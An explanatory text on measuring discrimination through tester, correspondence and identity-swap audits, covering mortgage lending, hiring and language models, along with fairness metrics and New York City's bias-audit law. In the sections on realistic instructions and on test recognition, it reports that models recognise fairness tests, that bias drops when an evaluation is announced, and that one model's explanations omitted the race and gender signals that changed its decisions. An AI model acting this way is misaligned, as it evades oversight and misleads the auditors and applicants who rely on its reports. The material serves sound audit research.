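Two visits can go differently by chance, for example because one loan officer was in a hurry. To remove these chance differences, Ross and colleagues subtract the last column from the one before it, which leaves a gap of 31 percentage points in the first row. On average, loan officers in Chicago quoted Hispanic testers loans $16,600 smaller than those they quoted the White partners. The subtraction understates discrimination against Black and Hispanic testers if some loan officers deliberately favour them.

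Testing many kinds of treatment also creates a risk of false findings. Ross and colleagues examined six broad kinds. Even if lenders treated everyone alike, six tests would have a 26 percent chance of producing at least one significant result at the usual 5 percent level, but only a 0.2 percent chance of producing three or more. In Chicago, four of the six tests were significant for Black testers and three for Hispanic testers. In Los Angeles, only one was significant for each group, so the researchers could not distinguish the overall pattern from equal treatment. Ross, Turner and colleagues (2008) reach the same conclusion in the published article.

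*All Other Things Being Equal* (Turner, Freiberg and colleagues, 2002), the US housing department's report on the same visits, used a looser 10 percent threshold and reported unequal treatment in both cities. It describes a Los Angeles loan officer who told a White tester she could borrow $332,500 and, within two days of that meeting, told her Black partner she could borrow $237,500. This pair proves little about the city, because White and Black testers there received the larger quote about equally often. The difference in advice about down payments is stronger evidence, because it remained significant after Ross and colleagues allowed for all 92 comparisons they had made.

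### How testers bring hidden factors back

One tester may be more talkative or confident than another. If testers of the same race are treated differently, something besides race must be affecting the results. Ross and colleagues found such differences in two of their four sets of visits, those with Hispanic testers in Chicago and Black testers in Los Angeles. They could not tell whether testers' behaviour also differed by race. There were few testers, so one unusual person could affect many visits.

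Training testers can also bias the results. The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman criticised earlier job-market tests for teaching testers about widespread discrimination during their training. Testers who expected to be turned down might unconsciously have behaved in ways that made rejection more likely.

### Emails to loan officers

When an enquiry is written, the researcher controls its manner and tone. For *Discrimination in Mortgage Lending* (2016), Hanson, Hawley and colleagues emailed 5,181 loan officers across the United States in 2012, sending each officer two emails a week apart. The emails asked about interest rates, fees or how to get a loan. The researchers randomly varied the sender's name, the wording and the credit score, which was between 700 and 750, between 600 and 650, or missing.

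Loan officers answered 68.3 percent of the emails from senders with typically White names and 65.7 percent of those from senders with typically Black names. This 2.6-point gap is statistically significant, but a sender with a Black name would need to write only about 4 percent more emails to get as many replies. Loan officers also sent follow-up messages to 6.9 percent of senders with White names and 5.2 percent of those with Black names.

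To express the gap in more familiar terms, Hanson and colleagues compared it with the effect of credit scores. Senders with high scores, which averaged 725, received replies 3.7 points more often than those with low scores, which averaged 625. If each point of credit score matters equally, having a Black name is equivalent to losing:

2.63 / 3.70 × 100 = 71 points

The 71-point figure applies only to whether loan officers answer an email, which depends very little on the credit score. Loan approval depends on the score far more, so the same racial gap in approvals would be equivalent to far fewer points. Both gaps in the calculation are also imprecise. Among loan officers who received one White and one Black name with the same kind of credit score, the racial gap was only 1.6 percentage points and not statistically significant. Using that gap would reduce the equivalent from 71 credit-score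 points to 44.

The gap was 0.7 points when both senders had high scores, 2.5 when neither gave a score and 4.8 when both had low scores. The gap was wider with low scores than with no scores, but stating either score should have narrowed it if loan officers simply assumed that Black senders had worse credit. Hanson and colleagues suggest that loan officers may see a low score as fixable for a White client but as a warning sign for a Black client. The Boston Fed researchers similarly concluded that lenders overlooked flaws more readily for White applicants.

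### Finding out who discriminates

Averages do not show which loan officers discriminated. Of the 3,882 officers who received one email from each group, 694 answered only the White sender and 624 answered only the Black sender. If no officer favoured Black senders and chance was equally likely to favour either sender, chance would also explain about 624 of the 694. Only about 70 of them, or one in ten, would have discriminated, so a regulator who accused all 694 would be wrong about most of them.

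Sending more applications to each decision-maker helps measure discrimination. In the best-known hiring experiment of this kind, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) usually answered each job advertisement with four fictitious résumés, two of higher and two of lower quality, using typically Black and typically White names.

Kline and Walters, in *Reasonable Doubt*, developed methods for finding discriminatory employers in such data. They found that most employers barely discriminate, while a few discriminate heavily. In one recent experiment, they estimate that at least 85 percent of the employers that contacted both White applicants and neither Black applicant were discriminating. They also calculate that a regulator who sent ten applications to each job would catch only 7 to 10 percent of the discriminatory jobs, but would wrongly flag fewer than 0.2 percent of the others.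 In 2022, they and Evan Rose applied the approach to whole companies by pooling the applications sent to each company's vacancies.

Discrimination may also depend on the type of job. Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026), in *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, analysed 36,880 applications from fictitious new graduates that researchers had sent to 9,220 job advertisements in 2016 and 2017. In management jobs, employers called back Black men 5.1 percentage points less often than White men with equivalent résumés. In office and administrative jobs, the gap was 1.7 points.

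The researchers also gave some applicants extra credentials at random, such as programming and data-analysis skills. Two of these credentials narrowed the gap between White men and other applicants by about 4 points in jobs where employers can judge applicants by fixed criteria, but did not narrow it in jobs that call for more subjective judgement. Braun and colleagues conclude that discretion allows more discrimination, though they could randomise only the credentials, not the kind of job.

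### When equal applications give a misleading result

Heckman and Siegelman also pointed out in 1993 that a résumé shows only part of an applicant's quality. Employers may think that two groups are equal on average in the part they cannot see, but that one group varies more. Better testers or identical résumés cannot solve this problem, which Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, calls perhaps the most damaging criticism of these experiments.

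Suppose an employer calls back anyone whose total quality appears to exceed a certain bar. The chance of a callback is:

Φ((q − c − h) / s)

Here q is the quality shown on the résumé, c is the bar, and h is any extra quality the employer demands from one group. The standard deviation s measures how much unseen quality varies, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. In this example, s is 1 for Blue applicants and 2 for Green applicants, and h is zero, so both groups face the same bar.

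| Quality shown on the matched résumés | Blue callbacks | Green callbacks | Apparent discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit below the bar | 16% | 31% | Against Blue |
| At the bar | 50% | 50% | None |
| One unit above the bar | 84% | 69% | Against Green |

An applicant one unit below the bar passes only if their unseen quality is unusually high, and an applicant one unit above it fails only if their unseen quality is unusually low. Both extremes are more common in the more variable group, so that group passes more often than the other when the résumés are below the bar and less often when they are above it. The direction of the apparent discrimination therefore depends on the quality of the résumés the researcher wrote.

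Employers in a correspondence study cannot see the quality that the résumés omit. If they all had the same beliefs and the same hiring standard, they would all make the same decision about a given résumé. To explain the percentages, Neumark suggests that employers may guess at the missing quality and make different errors, or that this quality may matter more at some firms than at others.

These gaps can count as discrimination. In the first row, the employer calls back a Green applicant more often than a Blue applicant with the same résumé because of beliefs about their groups, which fits the definition of disparate treatment used for the invented lenders. Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, still prefer to remove this part of the gap. They know of no legal writing that treats assumptions about variability as discrimination,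 and they argue that the gap arises because the researcher made all the applicants similar in quality. Real applicants range from weak to strong, so the effects in the first and third rows could cancel out. The criticism therefore weakens estimates of how much discrimination a typical applicant faces more than it weakens the claim that employers treated these particular applicants unequally.

### Neumark's correction

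Neumark showed that researchers can separate h from s by sending résumés of varying quality. Better qualifications raise callbacks less in the group whose unseen quality varies more, because unseen quality plays a larger part in which of its applicants meet the employer's standard. Researchers can therefore infer the difference in variability by comparing the effect of qualifications across groups.

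Suppose that employers do discriminate and demand half a unit of extra quality from Blue applicants, so h is 0.5. Blue callbacks are then 7 percent for the weaker résumés and 69 percent for the stronger ones. Green callbacks are still 31 and 69 percent. A researcher who sent only the stronger résumés would find no gap at all. With both kinds, the correction works as follows:

1. Convert the callback rates into positions on the bell curve. The Blue rates become −1.5 and 0.5, and the Green rates become −0.5 and 0.5.
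2. Compare the effect of better résumés. They move Blue applicants by 2 and Green applicants by 1, so unseen quality must vary twice as much among Green applicants.
3. Multiply the Green positions by 2 to put both groups on the same scale. They become −1 and 1. Blue applicants are half a unit lower at both levels, which is the extra quality that employers demand from them.

The correction assumes that unseen quality follows a bell curve and that a given qualification adds the same amount to perceived quality in both groups. The second assumption may not hold, because employers may discount a Black applicant's degree or experience. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, better résumés raised callbacks from 8.5 to 10.8 percent for White names, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent for Black names. Employers may have thought that Black applicants varied more in unseen quality, or they may have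 given Black applicants less credit for the same achievements, which would itself be discrimination.

If the study varied several qualifications, the researcher can partly check this assumption. A difference in variability should shrink the effect of every qualification by the same proportion, so if a degree counts half as much for one group, experience should also count half as much. But the check would not detect employers who discounted everything on a Black applicant's résumé equally, because that would produce the same pattern.

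Neumark and Rich found ten experiments, out of more than 80 conducted since 2000, with enough variation in applicants' quality to apply the correction. All ten had originally reported discrimination. After the correction, the rental housing experiments still showed discrimination. In the job market, just over half of the estimates fell to nearly zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. Losing significance is weaker evidence against discrimination than the other two changes, because the correction also has to estimate variability, which makes its results less precise. Researchers planning an audit study still have good reason to vary the applicants' quality from the start.

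In *A Robust Test of Prejudice for Discrimination Experiments*, Martin and Marx (2022) derive conditions on average outcomes that indicate prejudice regardless of what decision-makers learned about applicants from each group. They illustrate the test with Bertrand and Mullainathan's data.

### Whether a name signals race or class

A correspondence study signals race by changing the name on an application, but a name can also suggest other traits. Critics argue that distinctively Black names are more common in poorer families, so an employer who ignores an application from "Jamal" may be reacting to his presumed class. If so, changing the name has also introduced class as a hidden factor in the experiment.

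The objection is weaker if employers associate the name with poverty only because they think the applicant is Black, which is statistical discrimination. It is stronger if they would react the same way to a White applicant whose name suggested a poor background. Researchers can test this by including such names, or by stating the applicant's education and occupation so that the name reveals less about class. Neither method is perfect, because employers may still guess about the applicant's family.

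Hanson and colleagues chose first names that were common in one racial group and rare in the other among boys born in New York City in 1990, and added surnames from census data. They removed most names of Muslim or Jewish origin, which could also have signalled religion. These steps made the racial signal clearer but did not match the names on social class.

The choice of individual names also matters. In the same experiment, loan officers answered 72.6 percent of the emails from "Jake Krueger" and 65.8 percent of those from "Seth Baker". Both are typically White names, yet this difference is more than twice the average gap between the racial groups. Each name appeared on only about 520 emails, so much of the difference could be chance, but it shows why a study that uses one or two names per group is unreliable.

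Distinctive names also don't represent everyone in a group. Neumark notes that, strictly speaking, Bertrand and Mullainathan compared names that sound Black with names that do not. Many Black applicants have names that don't indicate their race, and an employer may learn it only at an interview. Testers who visit in person avoid this problem because the loan officer can see them, but the researcher must then deal with differences in how they behave. Tests that swap identities in prompts to language models usually rely on text alone, so they have the same problem with names.

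## Changing the applicant's identity in tests of AI models

An *identity swap* is an audit study run on a model. The auditor submits the same application twice, changing only a sign of the applicant's group, such as the name or the stated race, and compares the decisions. This method works better on software than on people. Mortgage testers have to stop at an enquiry, and an employer who received fifty near-identical résumés would notice. With a model, the auditor can submit the same file thousands of times, get a final recommendation each time, and clear the model's memory between requests so that one version does not affect the next.

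As in other audit studies, the two versions of an application cannot differ in a hidden factor such as reserves. Suppose the four invented lenders use software to make their decisions, and an auditor resubmits each of their 1,000 Blue applications as Green.

| Lender | Blue refusals that become approvals | Reserves of those applicants |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | – |
| B | 200 | All middling |
| C | 200 | 150 high, 50 middling |
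| D | 0 | – |

At lenders B and C, the swap changes 20 percent of the Blue decisions. This percentage is β in the omitted-variable formula. If the auditor repeats the test, lender B will refuse the same 200 people, while lender C will refuse a different 200.

### Running the test

1. Choose real or artificial files that cover the range of applicants the model will meet.
2. Choose a signal of group membership, and check that the model picks it up.
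3. Submit each version several times, with the instructions and settings that the real system uses.
4. Compare the decisions within each pair.
5. Estimate the uncertainty, treating results that share a file or a name as related.
6. Add a gap of known size to some of the data, and check that the analysis finds it.

Real files contain realistic combinations of facts, but also other clues to the applicant's identity. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, used the files of 801 people who had applied for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They made eight versions of each file, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. Besides changing names and pronouns, they replaced the colleges and removed details such as a mention of a husband or wife. They also asked the models to state each applicant's race and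 gender, and the answers usually matched the intended ones more than 90 percent of the time. Without this check, an auditor who finds no gap between groups cannot tell whether the model detected the applicant's race and gender at all.

Artificial files are easier to control but can be unrealistic. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) uses 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications, with incomes drawn at random from $40,000 to $150,000 and loans from $200,000 to $1 million. Random draws can pair a $40,000 income with a $1 million loan, a combination few real lenders would see.

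Repeated runs matter because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Auditors usually set the *temperature*, which controls how much chance affects the output, to zero, but some variation often remains. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy varied by up to 15 percent between runs of models configured to give fixed answers. It therefore measures how often decisions change when the same file is run again unchanged, and argues that an auditor cannot attribute changes to the identity swap if they occur less often than that.

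That rule works for a count of changed decisions, but the direction of the changes matters too. If lender C redraws its random refusals on every run, two runs of the same qualified Blue file will give different decisions 37.5 percent of the time (2 × 0.75 × 0.25). A swap to Green changes only 25 percent of these decisions, but every change is from refusal to approval, so lender C is discriminating.

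Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, give a clear example of the comparison within pairs. They count the pairs in which only the White applicant gets a callback (b) and those in which only the Black applicant does (c). With n pairs in total:

gap = (b − c) / n

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, b was 953, c was 443 and n was 24,024, so the gap was 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names. A standard test for paired data, McNemar's test, asks whether chance could produce such an imbalance:

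(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

Any value above about 3.8 is significant at the usual 5 percent level. Because each job advertisement supplied four pairs, the researchers also resampled whole advertisements at random 2,000 times and got a range of 1.8 to 2.4 points for the gap. The same care applies to names, because a million requests that use only ten names can reveal little about how the model treats other names.

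The average gap can also be small when many decisions change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) therefore reports both how many applicant profiles receive a different interest rate after a swap and by how much the rate differs. In the data from Gao and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, but the net gap was 3.0 points in favour of Black names. That implies about 2,180 pairs in which only the Black applicant got a callback and 1,460 in which only the White applicant did. The auditor would need to rerun unchanged files to tell how much of this was noise.

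### Language models and mortgage applications

In April 2024, Bowen and colleagues took 1,000 mortgage applications from the 2022 HMDA data and made six versions of each, varying the applicant's race (Black or White) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). They asked GPT-4 Turbo, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. They then repeated the experiment with weaker signals of race, and with an added instruction to "use no bias". The table shows how much worse Black applicants did than otherwise identical White applicants, or how much worse applicants from a state's most-Black city did than those from its least-Black city.

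| Signal of race | Gap in approvals (percentage points) | Gap in interest rates (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 8.5 | 35 |
| Stated race, with the instruction | About 0 | 14 |
| Name | 1.3 | 10 |
| City | Not significant | 6 |

Raising the credit score by 61 points increased the approval rate by 4.3 percentage points. Being Black therefore lowered the approval rate by as much as losing about 120 points of credit score. That figure is large partly because the score had little effect on approval, as in the experiment with emails to loan officers.

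Bowen and colleagues tested eight models from three companies, and all of them recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants. Approvals varied more, partly because one model approved everybody. Claude 3 Opus, from Anthropic, answered only 74 percent of the requests that described the applicant as Black, but nearly all that described the applicant as White. An auditor who dropped the incomplete pairs would miss this difference, so a failure to answer should count as a result.

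These models are several generations old, and the researchers did not expect lenders to use general-purpose models for underwriting without adapting them. The 8.5-point gap also depended on telling the model the applicant's race, which a lender would not normally do. The smaller gaps for names and cities are closer to what might happen in practice.

### Hiring tests that point the other way

Gaebler and colleagues also tested eight models in the spring of 2024, including the same version of GPT-4 Turbo as in the mortgage experiment. The models rated applicants for teaching jobs from 1 to 5. They generally gave Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher ratings than White applicants with the same file, and rated women above men. Models of the same generation favoured White applicants for mortgages but other groups for teaching jobs, so an auditor cannot assume that a result for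 one task applies to another.

In the later study, Gao and colleagues tested 14 models released between 2023 and 2026 on real advertisements for entry-level jobs. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo significantly favoured White applicants. Each of the 13 newer models either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.0 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap for race or gender. The researchers describe a reversal between generations, but only one of their models dates from 2023. In the teaching experiment, a version of GPT-3.5 favoured minority applicants, so the task may matter as much as the model's age.

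*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) reports a broader test of five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using 40,726 requests about hiring, consumer lending and medical triage. The researchers put 40 names on 12 basic files in each field and asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four applicants. None of the 36 comparisons between White names and those of other groups showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of less than half a point.

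The result for hiring decisions is strong evidence against a large effect of names in this test. The evidence is weaker for the lending and triage rankings. When Vohra and Ravikiran planted a gap of 0.50 positions in the triage rankings, their analysis recovered 0.48, but it could not reliably distinguish planted gaps of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. The study also does not rule out an effect of stated race, which was several times stronger than the effect of names in the mortgage experiment.

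### Realistic instructions and the choice of answers

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that a simple test can miss a gap that appears under realistic conditions. They asked models to screen real résumés for interviews, with names that signalled race and gender. Every request included an instruction against bias. When the requests included little other context, the gaps were close to zero.

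The researchers then added a company's name and location, and a description of its culture from its careers page. Given Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the models had to reason step by step before answering, but returned when they were also told to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Across the tests, the models consistently favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men, by up to 12 points. Removing phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

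These results show that an instruction such as "use no bias" does not reliably prevent discrimination. That instruction closed the approval gap in a short mortgage prompt, but similar instructions failed once Karvonen and Marks added ordinary details about the employer. Reading the model's explanations does not reliably reveal the discrimination either. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the signal of race or gender changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender.

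The answers a model is allowed to give can also create a gap between groups. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) asked nine open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) to compare pairs of résumés. The résumés differed only in a section on activities and interests, which sometimes hinted at an ethnic background. When the models had to choose a winner, the results implied that one group would be selected at only 39 percent of the rate for Anglo applicants. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models called at least 94 percent of the pairs equal. When forced to choose, the models had mostly picked whichever résumé came first.

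Vohra and Ravikiran found a similar effect in rankings. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, about twice the largest difference between racial groups. An auditor can control for this by putting each group in each list position equally often.

Small changes of wording seem to matter less. When Gaebler and colleagues reworded their instructions by translating them into another language and back, the gaps changed only modestly. Vohra and Ravikiran at first appeared to find a large effect of wording, but the Black and White names in that comparison were on different sets of applications. This accidentally reintroduced application quality, a hidden factor the experiment was designed to exclude. When they compared the same applications, the difference fell from 0.32 to 0.01.

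An auditor should therefore use the full instructions and answer format of the deployed system. Testing the same model with a short, neutral request may give a different result, in either direction.

### Models that recognise a test

Four identical applications under four names look like a discrimination test. Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models what such requests were for, and 89 percent of the answers identified a test of fairness or bias. The models also ranked all four applicants equally every time. But they did the same when the applicants differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and called those requests bias tests just as often. The models may therefore have ranked the applicants equally only because the applications were otherwise identical.

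To make the test less obvious, the researchers varied the quality of the applications within each request, but gave every racial group the same mix of strong and weak ones across many requests. Only 2 percent of the models' open-ended answers then described the request as a fairness test. When the researchers offered a list of possible purposes instead, the models picked "fairness test" 70 percent of the time. They picked it 74 percent of the time for similar requests with no racial contrast, so the list seems to have suggested the answer. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that questions that reveal whether one model has recognised a test can work hardly better than guessing on another.

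A biased model could look fair if it recognizes that it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes an experiment on a different kind of bias, the influence of a model's own values on its answers, in which a note announcing an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models tested. Racial gaps may not respond in the same way, but the result is a good reason to avoid obvious tests. A lender or employer could insert files with changed identities among its ordinary applications, which an outside auditor usually cannot do.

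### What else a name signals

Names can suggest class as well as race to a model, as they can to an employer. This is less of a problem with a mortgage file, which already includes the applicant's income, debts and credit score. A résumé contains less information about the applicant's background, so the model may infer more of it from the name.

First names can also signal age, because they go in and out of fashion. When Bowen and colleagues stated the applicant's age instead of race, GPT-4 Turbo recommended interest rates 17 basis points higher for 70-year-olds than for 30-year-olds. That is more than the 10-point gap between Black and White names. Using more old-fashioned names for one group could therefore produce part of an apparent racial gap. Auditors can match names by typical birth year or state the same age in every file.

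Signalling race in several ways helps to separate these explanations, because a name, a stated race and membership of a Black students' association are unlikely to suggest the same other things about an applicant. If all three produce a gap in the same direction, race is the most likely cause.

### Whether the variance criticism applies to a model

Heckman and Siegelman pointed out that if employers think one group's unseen quality varies more, the apparent discrimination depends on how good the matched résumés are.

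Like an employer's decision, a model's output may depend on what a name suggests about facts missing from the file. Testing at only one level of quality might then misrepresent the average gap, but the finding that the model treated the files in the test differently would still hold.

Auditors of models can deal with the criticism more easily than economists who send résumés to employers, because they can test thousands of files of every quality. Bowen and colleagues varied the credit score, and their regression implies roughly these approval rates:

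| Credit score | White | Black | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 654 | 93% | 80% | 13 points |
| 715 | 95% | 87% | 8.5 points |
| 776 | 97% | 93% | 4 points |

The gap gets smaller as the score rises but does not change direction. Neumark's correction would make the estimated discrimination larger. Moving from the lowest score to the highest shifts Black applicants by about 0.67 standard deviations on the bell curve and White applicants by 0.40. Under Neumark's assumptions, the smaller shift for White applicants would mean that their unseen quality varies more. Because most files are well above the bar for approval, that extra variation would lower White approvals, so the uncorrected gap would be too small. This calculation is rough, and it assumes that a better score helps both groups equally, which may be wrong.

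If the auditor uses a representative sample of real files, the average gap also describes the applicants the model will judge and no longer depends on the researcher's choice of one kind of applicant.

### Results that go out of date

Providers can change or withdraw a language model after an audit. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) measured the effect by running the same audit three times, in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 requests in total. The models decided whether to invest in a start-up, and how much. The audit varied the founder's name and university but kept the business the same.

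A year after the first round, two of its four models had been retired and a third was no longer available through the same service. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under its original name. In 2025, it gave founders with French names 0.30 standard deviations more money than founders with White American names. A year later, that difference was zero, and the advantage of an elite university had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations.

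The evidence that GPT-4.1 changed is a joint test of nine effects, which found a significant difference between the two years. No single change remained significant once Facchini allowed for the small number of names (36). The 2025 responses also lack a record of which model version produced them. Still, the instructions were identical in both years, and a repeat test five weeks after the second round gave much the same results as that round.

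Replacing a model can shrink a gap in one part of a decision while widening it in another. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and its successor widened that gap to 33 points. Among funded founders, however, the elite advantage in investment size fell from about €30,000 to €9,000, so an auditor who checked only investment size would have reported an improvement.

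Providers control when such changes happen. Facchini found that their stated notice periods ranged from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral had both promised six months for generally available models, but each gave three months when it retired a model in the study. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced this on its website, and the old name continued to work.

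A lender that relies on an outside model can protect itself by asking for a fixed version, recording which version produced each answer and repeating the swaps whenever the provider announces a change. It should also repeat them on a regular schedule, because the provider may not announce every change. Repeating the swaps takes little work if the auditor kept the original files and instructions. A lender that runs an open-weight model on its own computers decides when the model changes.

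### What a clean result leaves open

Suppose an auditor tests a current model with its real instructions, repeats the runs and finds that changing the applicant's name makes no difference. This rules out a large effect of the name on those decisions, but the model could still discriminate through other information in the file.

The invented lender E, which refuses everyone from the mostly Blue district of Southside, passes the test because changing an applicant's name doesn't change the postcode. Other details in real files can also indicate an applicant's group. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues from the teaching applications, the overall differences in ratings between groups hardly changed, and a simple statistical model could still predict applicants' race and gender quite accurately. Chen and Xiao kept names and languages out of the comparison,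 but models still identified the intended ethnic background from the description of activities about 76 percent of the time.

A model may be able to infer someone's background without using the inference. In the same study, any common effect of ethnic background on suitability scores was below 0.13 points out of 100. But Karvonen and Marks found that a single line on otherwise anonymous résumés had a substantial effect. Several models preferred applicants affiliated with Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those affiliated with Georgetown or Emory. Auditors can swap such details too, although a college or postcode may also carry information that an employer or lender is entitled to use. Auditors then have to decide which differences are justified, as in any test for disparate impact.

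A swap also cannot show whether the model judges risk equally well in both groups. Lender A's decisions stay the same after a swap whether people with low reserves would default 20 percent of the time or 8 percent, so the auditor still needs repayment records to check the model's accuracy in each group.

Bowen and colleagues ran a check of this kind on 1,000 approved loans with known credit scores and repayment histories. When the borrower's race was not stated, the model recommended rates 30 basis points higher for Black borrowers on average, but the gap fell to a statistically insignificant 5.5 basis points after controls for credit risk. The researchers also found no significant racial difference in missed payments. The sample was small and included no rejected applicants, so it provides little evidence about applicants near the threshold for approval.

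Finally, the swap does not test any person who acts on the model's recommendations. Suppose lender A's software would refuse 200 Green applicants and 400 Blue applicants, and the underwriters overrule it for 40 people in each group. A Green applicant whom the software would refuse is then twice as likely to be approved anyway. If the underwriters give Green applicants more benefit of the doubt, the lender discriminates even though its software passes every swap. To find out, the auditor has to examine the final decisions and what the underwriters knew when they made them.

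## Judging the fairness audits in use today

Companies that audit AI systems for fairness report measures from computer science, such as demographic parity or equalized odds, and rarely mention economists' benchmark tests or outcome tests. Most of these measures are simplified versions of those tests, and hidden factors can distort their results in the same ways.

### Translating the fairness measures

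*Demographic parity* requires a system to approve the same share of each group. An auditor who checks for it runs a benchmark test without controls. US employment regulators use a looser version, the *four-fifths rule*. They generally treat a selection rate below 80 percent of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, their term for disparate impact. The four invented lenders all approve 60 percent of Blue applicants and 80 percent of Green applicants, a ratio of 0.75, so all four break the rule, including the two that treat everyone alike.

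The rule can also miss large gaps. In the 2018 and 2019 mortgage data, lenders approved about 82 percent of Black applicants and 92 percent of White applicants. The ratio of these rates, 0.89, satisfies the rule, even though lenders refused Black applicants more than twice as often as White applicants.

*Predictive parity* requires approved applicants in each group to repay at the same rate. This is an outcome test, so it has the problem of infra-marginality. *Equalized odds* requires the groups to have equal approval rates among applicants who would repay, and also among those who would default. An auditor can't check this without knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid.

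*Counterfactual fairness* requires that each person would have received the same decision if they had belonged to the other group all along. This is stricter than an identity swap, which changes only the group signal in the file. Suppose past employers underpaid Blue people, so 400 of lender A's Blue applicants have low reserves instead of 200. Lender A would have approved 200 more of these applicants if they had been Green, so it fails. If the difference has nothing to do with being Blue, lender A passes. The auditor needs a causal model to determine which explanation is right, and leaving an important factor out of the model can reverse the result.

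| Measure | Lender A | Lender B | Lender C | Lender D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Predictive parity | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Equalized odds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Counterfactual fairness | Depends on why reserves differ | Fails | Fails | Depends on why reserves differ |
| *Different rule for Blue applicants?* | *No* | *Yes* | *Yes* | *No* |

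### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known argument about fairness measures began in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. Its reporters followed people in Broward County, Florida, for two years. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of White defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of White defendants as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the software was biased against Black defendants.

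Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that its scores meant much the same for both groups. Among defendants with a medium or high score in ProPublica's data, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of White defendants reoffended. Northpointe relied on predictive parity, while ProPublica compared both kinds of error, as equalized odds requires.

Both calculations were correct. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, v the share of flagged people who reoffend, and s the share of reoffenders whom the software flags. The share of non-reoffenders whom it wrongly flags is then:

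false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × s

In the Broward data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of White defendants reoffended. Suppose that, in both groups, 60 percent of the defendants flagged as high risk had reoffended and 60 percent of those who reoffended had been flagged. The false positive rates would still have been 42 percent for Black defendants and 26 percent for White defendants. A score can therefore satisfy Northpointe's measure perfectly and still fail ProPublica's by a wide margin when groups reoffend at different rates.

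Zaccour and colleagues blame disputes like this largely on auditors' limited access to data. Better access would have helped explain why the scores differed, but it could not have made the two measures agree. It also might not have corrected the recorded outcome, which depends on arrests and charges, as in the New York bail study. The difference in p may therefore partly reflect policing, and neither side's calculation would reveal that.

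### What New York City asks auditors to measure

Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers that use software to make or substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions must have it independently audited every year, publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that they use the software. Anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the tool does not count as independent, according to the definition reproduced in AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the law as the first of its kind in the country. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since July 2023, according to its *AEDT FAQ*.

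The calculation is simple. Under Rules of the City of New York's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, the auditor works out the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the most selected group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

The auditor does this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) calls the method consistent with the federal guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. But the city sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool.

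*Null Compliance* (2024) calls these audits "disparate impact audits" because they measure only that kind of bias, and only by race and gender. Even that name is too broad, since an impact ratio can support the first step of a disparate-impact case but doesn't show whether the employer can justify the gap. Every qualification the tool considers is a hidden factor in the published result.

The rules let auditors combine records from several employers, which can hide another factor, the employer each person applied to. Suppose one employer selects 80 percent of the applicants from each group and another selects 20 percent. If three-quarters of Green applicants and one-quarter of Blue applicants apply to the first employer, the combined selection rates are 65 percent for Green applicants and 35 percent for Blue applicants. The impact ratio for Blue applicants is then 0.54, although neither employer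 treats the groups differently.

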